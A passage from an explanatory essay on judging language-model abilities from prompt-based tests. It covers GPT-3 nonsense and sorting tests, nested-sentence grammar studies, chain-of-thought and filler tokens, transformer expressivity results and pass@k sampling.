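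But GPT-3 was also responding to features of the examples unrelated to whether they were nonsense. It rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", and Sabeti noticed that both of the prompt's questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. After he added two sensible "How" questions, about changing a tyre and radios, GPT-3 answered correctly. He also rewrote some of the prompt's nonsense questions as sensible ones, and GPT-3 rejected six of the eight rewrites. One was "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", which it apparently rejected because a nonsense example mentioned rainbows and Hawaii.

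Two years later, Davis (2022) suspected more generally that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones. He started from a later version of the prompt, by the LessWrong user rictic, and added "I don't know" as a third permitted reply so that GPT-3 could distinguish nonsense from ignorance. GPT-3 replied "Yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. Both questions are odd but meaningful. They got the same reply under rictic's original wording, so Davis's changes weren't the cause. GPT-3 also replied "I don't know" when he asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*.

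Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable, and acknowledged that his sample was very small. He also noted that people might well say "yo be real" to a meaningful question if it was strange enough. Even so, his test substantially changes what Sabeti's 14 out of 15 means. That score shows that GPT-3 could detect some feature that usually accompanies nonsense, but not that it could recognise nonsense itself. Testing that requires questions that either have the feature or are nonsense, but not both, and GPT-3 did much worse on those.

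### Three ways to ask for a sorted list

Prompts can be expected to understate what a model can do. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) points out that GPT-3 learned to continue text by all sorts of people, many of them ignorant or confused. Predicting such text well means making the mistakes its writer would make. A mouse that knows the way through a maze will use that knowledge to reach the food, but GPT-3 was trained to give a likely answer, whether or not it was right.

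A commenter on the post reported how often GPT-3 could sort a list of five integers. It succeeded 28% of the time with a plain description of the task, 50% with ten worked examples, and 76% with a prompt in the style of Python documentation and no examples. The Python prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so the commenter concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort but often failed to access the ability.

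The blogger replied that GPT-3 probably contained nothing like a sorting procedure. It might instead have stored compressed memories of many programming tutorials, each showing a short list before and after sorting, and some average of these would usually put five small numbers in order. The blogger took the instability across prompts as a sign that the ability wasn't general.

Luck can't explain any of the three scores, because five different numbers have 120 possible orders and a random shuffle would be right less than 1% of the time. The dispute is over how far the ability extends, and testing longer lists or unfamiliar kinds of items would help to settle it. GPT-3 should sort at least some of these correctly if it has learned a sorting procedure, but its accuracy should drop quickly if it is averaging remembered tutorials.

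### What a run of failures rules out

If GPT-3 had a 76% success rate with one prompt, a tester who used another could easily have underestimated it. How much does a run of failures show, then? Suppose that a model succeeds on each try with probability $p$, and that the tries are independent. All $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest success rate that is still compatible with $n$ failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this equal to 0.05:

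$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Lacker's post shows only one GPT-3 answer to most of its questions, and a single failure rules out only success rates above 95%. Ten tries without a success would put the rate below 26%, and a thousand would put it below about 0.3% (all at 95% confidence).

At temperature zero the tries aren't independent, so a thousand runs give no more information than one. At any temperature, the bound applies only to the prompt and sampling method that produced the failures. If the model failed a thousand times to sort a list after a plain description, that would not be direct evidence of how it would do with the Python prompt.

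A tester can learn more by sampling prompts as well. Suppose a tester defines a large set of reasonable wordings, draws a thousand at random, tries each once and sees only failures. Then the average success rate over the whole set is below about 0.3%. One unusual wording might still work, but the failures can't be due to an unlucky choice of wording by the tester.

Another way is to look at the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. Gwern did this for parity, the task of telling whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. However many examples the prompt included, GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probability. Better sampling can't fix this, because the probabilities give no indication of which answer is right. The result covers only one family of prompts, but it is far better evidence of a missing ability than a list of wrong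 answers. Gwern didn't dismiss failures as evidence, but said that a tester should rule out bad prompts, bad sampling and similar problems before concluding that language models can't do something.

### When a success proves less than it seems to

Gwern's maxim also overstates what a success shows. The reworded grape juice question offered only two answers, so a coin toss would have got it right half the time. Someone who tried five such wordings and tossed a coin for each would have a 97% chance of at least one correct answer. GPT-3's users were doing something similar without meaning to. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* warned that they could retry until they liked the answer, trim off the bad parts, and post only the interesting transcripts.

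GPT-3 can also succeed at a task by reciting text it has memorized. Gwern could not get it to write a new version of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" under any settings, because it kept reproducing chunks of the original. If someone asked GPT-3 for a nonsense poem and got "Jabberwocky", that would be little evidence that it could write good verse. By contrast, in an example from their list, Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a passage by Thomas Mann in which a dog is chasing a hare and the hare suddenly swerves. GPT-3 continued that the dog was left behind with a despairing howl. That fits the story but isn't what Mann wrote, so recall of the passage doesn't explain it.

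Other successes may happen for the wrong reason. Marcus and Davis also ran the cranberry story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of grape juice. At temperature zero, GPT-3's continuation sent the drinker to hospital each time, and Marcus and Davis marked all three as successes. But the drinker had also died in the grape juice version, so GPT-3 may have been predicting disaster from the way the story was told, whatever the drink was.

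Finally, the prompt may supply part of the answer. The reworded grape juice question raised the possibility that the mixture was safe, which was missing from GPT-3's original continuation. Sabeti's correction for the hard drive question worked because he already knew that the question made sense. This is why nostalgebraist says that someone who tunes a prompt is testing a human and a machine together, rather than the machine alone. One remedy is to tune the prompt on some questions and then test it, unchanged, on others. But nostalgebraist accepts that a prompt that works on every variation of a task would show that the model knows how to do it.

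With these corrections, the maxim supports two narrower conclusions. A model has an ability if, with a prompt fixed in advance, it succeeds on new and varied items more often than guessing, memory or the contents of the prompt can explain. Failures show that its success rate is low under the conditions tested, but they make it likely that the ability is missing only if those conditions were varied enough to include the ones where the ability would probably appear. By this standard, GPT-3 had some ability to sort short lists. It could also tell blatant nonsense from common questions, but not from strange ones. There are too few runs of the grape juice, table and lemonade examples to judge whether it had the abilities they tested.

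Results from later models can't settle those cases. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a user who asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and got contradictory answers. A couple of months later, GPT-3 gave sensible answers to questions it had failed, and the user wondered whether human labelers had corrected them. Chatbots of 2025 and 2026 would very probably get nearly all the 2020 questions right without any special prompt. But they have different weights and much more training, and the questions have been online for years with explanations of the right answers. A fair test needs new questions, like the ones with hidden impossible premises that Wu and colleagues wrote in 2026. Even the best model they tested often failed those.

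## Nested sentences: a grammar test that models failed until the task was shown to them

Much of the argument over GPT-3 relied on single transcripts, but linguists had a test with thousands of sentences, a fixed scoring rule and human results for comparison. The test uses *centre-embedded* sentences, in which one clause sits in the middle of another, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed." Adding a second such clause makes the sentence hard to follow but still grammatical, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed."

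These sentences are easy to score because each verb has to agree with its own subject. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" agrees with "man" and "are" agrees with "keys". A person or model that matches a verb to the wrong noun may write "hold" because of "keys", or "is" because of "cabinet".

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, fed models each sentence up to a verb and compared the probabilities of the verb's singular and plural forms. A model passes an item if it gives the right form the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The largest GPT-2 model was close to perfect on both verbs in short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are". When a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" was added, all four sizes of GPT-2 fell below chance on the inner verb in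 one condition, where a singular noun sits between two plural ones. In sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", they chose "hold" more often than "holds". They still did better than chance on the outer verb, which is further from its subject.

A score below chance means that the models were relying on whether nouns were singular or plural rather than guessing, but too often they relied on the wrong nouns. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that these models handle syntax in a brittle way compared with humans.

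### What the humans had been told

The human results came from the group's earlier study, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Its participants were 61 native Italian-speaking psychology students. The researchers told them that some sentences would contain violations and asked them to press a key as soon as they noticed one. Each of the two sessions began with 40 practice trials that used different vocabulary. After every trial, including practice trials, the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad..."). Each student judged 540 sentences in all. Even so, when the two subjects in a longer sentence differed in number, the students did only marginally better than chance on the inner verb (p = 0.028).

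Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2023) that the models had no instructions, practice or feedback. He reran the test on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model much larger than GPT-2, and put several example sentences before each test item. With the examples, Chinchilla did better than the students even in the hardest conditions (Millière, *Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). Millière and Rathkopf add that prompted models matched or beat the human results even on sentences nested more deeply than any the students saw.

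Size alone probably doesn't explain the change from below chance to better than human, because the even larger GPT-3 had done no better than chance in the condition that GPT-2 failed. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data. The students seem to have been near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after their practice trials, so their final scores partly reflected further practice during the experiment.

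The students and the models also did somewhat different tasks. The students had to notice that something was wrong, and the researchers counted the violations they missed, while the models only had to favour one of two verb forms. A student inclined to call doubtful sentences correct would miss many violations without guessing. Lampinen's prompt removed the most obvious unfairness in the comparison, but it did not remove this difference.

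### Did the examples teach the rule?

The students had spoken Italian since infancy, so the 40 practice trials showed them what to look for rather than teaching them the grammar. One can say much the same of Chinchilla, whose training text contained an enormous number of verbs agreeing with their subjects, while the prompt contained only a handful.

The examples may also have led the model to predict careful writing, with fewer of the slips that models learn to reproduce from ordinary text. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" as an incorrect but likely sentence. Such slips can't fully explain a score below chance, though, because writers would have to get the inner verb wrong more often than right.

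The more sceptical explanation is that the examples taught the model a shortcut. In every sentence of the form Lakretz and colleagues used, the first verb agrees with the second noun and the second verb with the first noun. A model could learn this pattern from a few examples and get everything right without following the nesting.

Deeper nesting is a good check on whether models follow the recipe, because the recipe then gives wrong answers. With one more clause, the first verb agrees with the third noun. Success on deeper sentences is evidence that models weren't following the recipe, at least where the examples in the prompt were shallower than the test sentence. Prompts with other constructions and words provide a similar check.

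A stricter control comes from research on *probes*, small programs trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. A probe may succeed because that activity contains the information, or because the probe learned to work out the answer during its own training. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, whose work Millière describes, therefore also trained probes on randomly assigned labels. If a probe does nearly as well on these, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the model itself contains the information.

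The equivalent for prompts would be to invent an agreement rule that no language has and show the model as many examples of it as of the real one. For example, the verb might have to be plural whenever the second noun names an animal. If the model learned this rule as readily as ordinary agreement, then a few examples can teach a rule of that kind, and Chinchilla's success would be weak evidence that it had learned the grammar before the prompt. If the model learned only the real rule, it must already have had most of what it needed. The invented rule would have to be about as complicated as the real one, which is hard to arrange.

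### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Models can do much worse when researchers ask them to judge a sentence directly, which the nested-sentence studies never did. Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada (2023) showed three versions of GPT-3 80 English sentences and asked whether each was grammatically correct. The models did only slightly better than chance, gave unstable answers, and leaned towards "yes". The researchers concluded that the models fail to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

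Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two whole sentences. A model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

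The models had perfect or near-perfect scores on every construction except centre embedding, where the human participants scored 47.1%. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its counterpart, as measured by the models' probabilities, the more people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two versions of GPT-3.

Hu and colleagues found two further problems. Dentella's group had asked models for open-ended replies but had people press one of two keys. When models got the same wording and two options as people, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, although the two older models stayed near chance. The answer key was also open to dispute, because it marked sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical when 43% of participants accepted them.

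The gap between the two methods also appears beyond those 80 sentences. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared them on six models and several tasks. In one example, the direct method is to give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are". The other is to quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Reading the probabilities generally worked as well or better, and the two methods agreed less when the question was less like plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a bad score on such questions doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

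In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song and Mahowald (2025) tested whether a model's answers about grammar reflect its own probabilities. If so, the answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict the probabilities of a nearly identical model. After testing 21 open models, Song and Mahowald concluded that researchers should not treat a model's prompted answers as a report of what it has learned about grammar.

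Dentella and Leivada object that nobody can read probabilities out of a person, so using them makes the comparison with humans unfair. They also hold that grammaticality is absolute, whereas comparing a pair of sentences only shows which one a model assigns the higher probability. The second objection has some force. Probability depends on length, subject matter and rare words as well as on grammar, and most of these other influences cancel out only when a sentence is compared with a closely matched one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, predicted from a theoretical analysis that probability would separate unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly, and confirmed it with 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Wang, in *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, similarly found that in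 tests of centre embedding, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 gave different probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences but did not reproduce people's categorical judgments.

The paired tests establish that a model's predictions are sensitive to a grammatical difference, but not that the model has anything like a category of ungrammatical sentences. Two studies from 2026 look for such a category inside the model. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* suggests that internal activity may encode grammaticality as something distinct from probability. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* explains that a convincing result would need a probe whose success does not come from differences in probability or from other features of the sentences used to train it.

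### Why the test format matters more for small models

Developmental psychologists call the extra difficulties in a test *task demands*. A child may know the answer but misunderstand the question or forget part of it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such demands lower the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones. They gave 13 base models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, four kinds of task in two formats each. For grammar and word prediction, they compared asking the model a question with measuring the probabilities it assigned to text. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write an answer with checking whether it favoured the right one among fixed options.

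If $a$ is a model's accuracy in the less demanding format and $b$ its accuracy in the more demanding one, then the *demand gap* is

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

A model that scores 90% and 60% has a gap of about 1.8, and one that scores 95% and 90% has a gap of about 0.7. (For word prediction, Hu and Frank used a difference in log probability instead.)

The gap generally shrank as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and, barely, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the other kind of reasoning. In the Pythia family, however, the gap on the reasoning tasks hardly changed with size, and on the grammar question Pythia and OLMo models were near chance at every size tested. The gap also shrank across training checkpoints of one OLMo model, because its directly measured word predictions levelled off early while its answers to questions about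 the next word kept improving.

A small model that fails a grammar question and a large one that passes may differ mainly in how well they handle questions, so their results alone don't show that grammatical ability appears suddenly at some size.

The less demanding format can also overstate a model's ability. In one reasoning problem, the model has to find the price of a coat, given that a chair is $10 dearer and that the total for both is $13. It passes in the fixed-options format if it gives the correct $1.50 a higher probability than the tempting $3. Small models did slightly prefer correct answers to tempting ones, but they gave a much higher probability to other, odd answers. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the written format was hiding an ability to solve the problem.

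### Deeper nesting, stranger meanings

Later work partly supports Lampinen's result. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave people and a large set of models the same comprehension questions on seven difficult constructions, including double centre embedding. Models did better than people overall but still struggled. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Daniel Hardt in which models were almost perfect on centre-embedded sentences when given examples.

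But a correct answer about a dog and a cat may come from knowing what dogs do to cats. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) paired ordinary nested sentences with odd ones of the same form, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." They tested three models, each with and without a reasoning mode, on up to six levels of nesting. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% at the first level to between 24% and 52% at the sixth. Models did equally well on ordinary and odd sentences at the first two levels, but from the third level they did better on the ordinary ones. At the sixth level, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 81% on the easiest questions for ordinary sentences and 43% for odd ones. The syntax was the same, so the model must have been relying partly on what was plausible.

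The lowest scores are harder to interpret. One of the hardest questions asks about the consequence of the dog's "involvement" in "The dog that the mailman startled barked", and the expected answer is "none". On ordinary sentences with a single nested clause, Claude got 45% of such questions right, but 99% of the easiest ones. The odd wording is a more likely cause than the grammar. The human comparison is too small to help. It had three people per sentence, and their accuracy on ordinary sentences fell to 39% at the third level and then rose to 72% at the fourth.

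The easiest questions, such as "What did the waiter do?", don't have this problem. Switching on Claude's reasoning mode raised its score on these questions from 43% to 92% for the odd sentences at the sixth level. The mode lets the model write out its working before it answers, but adds no information about the sentence.

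## Arithmetic word problems: answers that improve when the model writes out its steps

Claude's reasoning mode is a trained version of something researchers first did with a prompt. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues put worked solutions in front of a maths question, and large models then worked through the new question in the same way. Soon afterwards, Kojima, Gu and colleagues got much of the same effect without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, 2022).

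"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" tests the effect of adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" after a problem. The model first continues the text from that sentence. A program then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the end of the model's working and takes the next number the model writes as the answer. In one problem, Kaleb buys 14 boxes of sweets with 6 pieces in each and gives 5 boxes away. The model wrote that 14 boxes hold 84 pieces and 5 boxes hold 30, which leaves 54. In the comparison condition, the model had to give the number straight away. All runs used temperature zero, and the weights never changed.

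The sentence greatly helped the largest models but did not help small ones. In these selected results, MultiArith is a set of word problems that require several operations, GSM8K is a harder set, and PaLM is a Google model.

| Model | Problems | Answer at once | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | MultiArith | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| OPT, 13 billion | MultiArith | 3.7% | 2.2% |
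| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | MultiArith | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | MultiArith | 3.3% | 19.0% |
| text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned GPT-3 | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | GSM8K | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | GSM8K | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% |

Some of the gains on other tasks are much smaller than they look, because changing how the model is asked for its answer also raises the score. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, writing out steps raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer with a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without any steps. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, steps raised the score from 12.8% to 91.4%, but the plain wording alone raised it to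 53.8%, about what guessing would give. The arithmetic gains remain with the plain wording. On MultiArith, writing out steps still raised the score from 22.7% to 79.3%.

Two of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that many researchers contributed to. The sentence raised accuracy from 49% to 68% on questions about dates, and from 31%, slightly worse than guessing, to 52% on questions about who ends up with which object after three people make a series of swaps. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2022) then collected 23 BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier models, asked for answers without steps, had not beaten the average human rater. With worked examples in the prompt, PaLM beat that average on 10 of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex beat it on 17.

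Kojima and colleagues also tried 15 other openings on MultiArith. "First," scored 77%, "Let's think" 58%, "Don't think. Just feel." 19% and "Abrakadabra!" 16%. So the extra text has to lead the model to write out its working. Eight worked examples raised the score to 93%, but worked examples may teach a method. The word "First" can't, so its success is better evidence that the model had already learned how to do these problems. Nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what text-davinci-002 had trained on, and its fine-tuning may have included similar solutions. The smaller but clear gain in the original GPT-3 suggests that such fine-tuning wasn't the whole cause.

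### A fixed number of layers for each token

All these models are *transformers*, which process text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines the results that the layer below computed at that position and at earlier ones. Results only move up the stack, so the eleventh layer can use a result from the tenth, but the fifth can't. A model with 40 layers can therefore perform at most 40 successive layers of computation before it produces a token, however long the prompt is. A longer prompt adds positions, which the model processes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

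Writing a token gets around this limit, because the token enters at the bottom of the stack and goes through all the layers again. Writing $T$ tokens before the answer allows up to about $40\times(T+1)$ sequential layers of computation. But only the token itself returns to the bottom, so the model has to write down any partial result that needs many more layers of work.

Suppose that five people, A to E, sit in a row and change seats in pairs:

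| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| seats 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| seats 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| seats 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| seats 4 and 5 | C E B A D |

Each row depends only on the row above and one swap, so a model that writes out every row has little to do at each step, however long the list is. A model that has to give the final order immediately must process the whole list within its layers. It can save layers by working in parallel, combining the first two swaps into one rearrangement while it combines the next two, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take about ten rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the list and the number of layers is fixed, so some lists will be too long. Nobody knows a shortcut that avoids this for five people. There is one for three or four, so the three-person task from BIG-Bench isn't an example of this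 limit.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit by training small transformers on sequences of rearrangements of this kind, with 60 possible final orders. Without written steps, two-layer models kept track through about 8 rearrangements, four-layer models through about 30, and eight-layer models through about 110. More practice at each step would probably not have changed these limits much, since training had already given the models the correct order at every point in the sequence. Models that wrote out the order after each rearrangement were always right, up to the longest sequences tested (128). Replacing the written orders with filler just before the answer reduced accuracy to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

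### What Merrill and Sabharwal prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, ask how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. This number can depend on the input length, $n$.

| Tokens written first | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in a class called TC⁰ |
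| about $\log n$ | at most slightly more |
| about $n$ | everything a finite-state machine can do, and perhaps more |
| any polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, if its width can grow with the input. A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can solve the seating problem with one state for each of the 120 possible orders. So transformers can solve it if they are allowed to write a number of tokens proportional to the number of swaps.

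The proof that transformers can't solve the problem without written steps depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't include every problem of this kind, which most complexity theorists believe. The positive results apply to a slightly idealised transformer in which, for example, each part of the attention mechanism spreads its weight evenly over the positions it selects and gives none to the rest. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, still places essentially all known results for transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

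These theorems don't explain why "Let's think step by step" helped with Kaleb's sweets. That problem takes two or three operations, which a model with dozens of layers has more than enough layers to do in one pass, but GPT-3 had apparently not learned to do them that way. He and colleagues found something similar when they described the rearrangement task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. With its full working, it got 62% right for sequences of only four rearrangements. With filler in place of the working, or with no working, it never got more than 3% at any length. It did just as badly on easier versions that have a known one-pass solution. A particular model can therefore need written steps on problems much easier than the ones for which every transformer needs them.

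On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of four open reasoning models fell by 52 to 60 percentage points when filler replaced their written steps. Shuffling the sentences in those steps hardly changed accuracy, presumably because the models could still find the sentence that gave the answer. Nobody knows how many of these problems some transformer could solve in a single pass, so the drop shows how much these four models relied on their written steps, but not whether the problems require them.

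### Dots in place of steps

A model that writes out its steps gets more positions to compute on and partial results to read back. Researchers can separate the effects of the two by replacing the steps with meaningless tokens, which keeps the extra positions but removes the partial results.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a chat model with 175 billion weights. Writing out steps raised its score on algebra problems from 28% to 43%. Replacing the steps with equally long strings of "..." gave no improvement on these problems or on any of seven other sets of questions, and slightly lowered some scores. Cutting the steps short changed the model's final answer to the algebra problems more than 60% of the time, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier questions, where it scored at least 82% without any steps. So the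 content of the steps mattered most on the problems where writing them helped most.

Dots can help in principle, though. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, and the sums keep only the last digit in each place. On lists of 12 items, the model was always right when it had dots before the answer. Without dots it scored 66%, close to guessing, despite five times as many training steps. Dots suit this search because it splits into independent parts. The model can use each dot to add one pair of items, and a later layer can then check all the pairs against the rest of the list.

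The model learned to use the dots only because half of its training examples had the sums of the pairs written out where the dots would go. When it was trained with dots alone, it did no better than without them. In eight of nine runs, training on worked solutions whose steps depended on earlier results also failed to teach it to use the dots.

Dots can't replace steps that depend on one another in an arbitrarily long chain. The dots are fixed in advance, so the model can process them all in one pass, which adds parallel computation but no more sequential steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows the difference on parity, the task on which GPT-3's probabilities were no use to Gwern. An idealised transformer in which each attention head attends to only one position can solve parity by writing out steps, using a number of tokens proportional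 to the length of the string. With dots, the number needed grows faster than any polynomial in that length.

Newer large models get some benefit from filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer maths problems immediately, but put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on 907 fairly easy competition problems. Repeating the problem five times gave the same gain. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing measurable from filler on a similar test with generated arithmetic. Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the competition problems when it could write out its reasoning, about eight times the gain from filler.

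In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internal activity of two open models at the filler positions. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The researchers could read the intermediate values from the model's activity at the filler positions. When they copied that activity from one problem into another, the answer to the first problem became much more likely, so the model was using it. The values appeared in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as in a pass without filler. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that computation over filler looks more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like step-by-step reasoning.

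But gains from filler don't always come from extra computation. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication even when the filler positions had no access to the question, so the computation there could not have used the numbers to be multiplied. The choice of filler also mattered in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), where full stops worked best for one small model on one test and line breaks on another. Filler may sometimes work as a cue, like any other change of prompt, so experiments that use it to measure the value of extra computation need to control for this.

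### Room to work, or a more powerful system

One could conclude from this that the trained model had the ability to solve word problems and only needed to write out its steps. One could also conclude that the model together with the process of writing tokens and reading them back is a more powerful system, and that this system has the ability rather than the model.

The theorems support the second conclusion for long chains of dependent steps. If the usual conjecture holds, no transformer can follow arbitrarily many swaps among five people in one pass. A transformer can do it by writing out the order after each swap. Writing adds computing power here, so it would be wrong to say that the model could do the task all along without writing.

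The program that feeds each token back into the model contains no arithmetic. It did the same job for GPT-J, which got 2.5% of the problems right after "Let's think step by step", as for text-davinci-002, which got 78.7%, so the difference must come from the weights. A calculator, by contrast, gives the right product whichever model sends it the numbers. A model that writes out its steps is more like a person who needs paper to multiply six-digit numbers but still knows how to multiply.

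Kojima and colleagues also ran the same loop in both conditions, but the comparison prompt left no room for working before the number. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the loop is a background condition and the ability belongs to the trained function. Even if we credit the function and loop together, that system existed before anyone typed the sentence. On either view, the sentence brought out an existing ability to solve these problems *with written working*. That qualification matters because the same model solved fewer than one in five without working.

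A model that can do each step of a long problem may still fail the whole problem, even when it writes out its working. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will get all 100 steps of a problem right only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}\approx0.37$). Qwen3-32B's accuracy with its full working fell from 62% for four rearrangements to 29% for eight.

### Why universality doesn't establish a skill

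A computer is *universal* if, given enough time and memory, it can run any program. Transformers that can write out unlimited steps are universal in this sense, but this does not by itself show that a language model has a latent ability to do anything a computer can do.

Most of these proofs don't support the inference because they show only that suitable weights exist. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes that Merrill and Sabharwal's result means we can't rule out general reasoning in transformers, but doesn't show that models trained to predict text have learned it. Training can fail to find a solution that exists. A study by He and colleagues included a sequence task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly, but the models they trained to do it without written steps got only a quarter of the long sequences right.

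Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, avoid this objection by working with an existing trained model. They show that 2,027 simple rules are enough to simulate a universal computer. Each rule uses the symbols at the front of a string to determine what to add at the end. They conclude that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a suitable prompt, temperature zero and unlimited output, can run this simulation without changes to its weights.

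This shows that Gemini can follow these rules. But a universal computer needs a program to do anything useful, and in this construction the program is part of the input. To make Gemini play chess this way, someone would have to write a chess program and encode it as a string of symbols. Gemini could then apply the rules one at a time without having learned anything about chess. The same string would work on any other system that follows the rules, so the quality of the play would depend on the program, not the model.

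If success of this kind were enough, Gemini would have every skill that anyone could write a program for, including those it fails to show in ordinary use. No test could then distinguish a skill it had learned from one it had not. Kojima's result is much more informative, because "Let's think step by step" contains no program for solving word problems, so the model had to supply the method.

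## Repeated sampling: problems solved once in many attempts

A tester can also give the model many attempts at the same problem with the same prompt. At any temperature above zero its answers vary, so one may be right even if most are wrong. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, and *coverage* is the share of a set of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

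Some researchers treat these numbers as measures of latent ability. According to *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a model that fails a problem once may still "possess the latent ability to solve it given more tries". *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls coverage the primary measure of a language model's reasoning capacity.

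### Counting successes

Pass@k became a standard measure after *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) used it to test Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on computer code. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems, each with automatic tests of a program's output. Codex passed the tests for 28.8% of the problems in a single attempt, and for 70.2% at least once in 100 attempts.

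If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, is $1-(1-p)^k$. Codex solved one of the problems, undoing a simple scrambling of a string, with probability 0.005 per attempt, which gives it a 39% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

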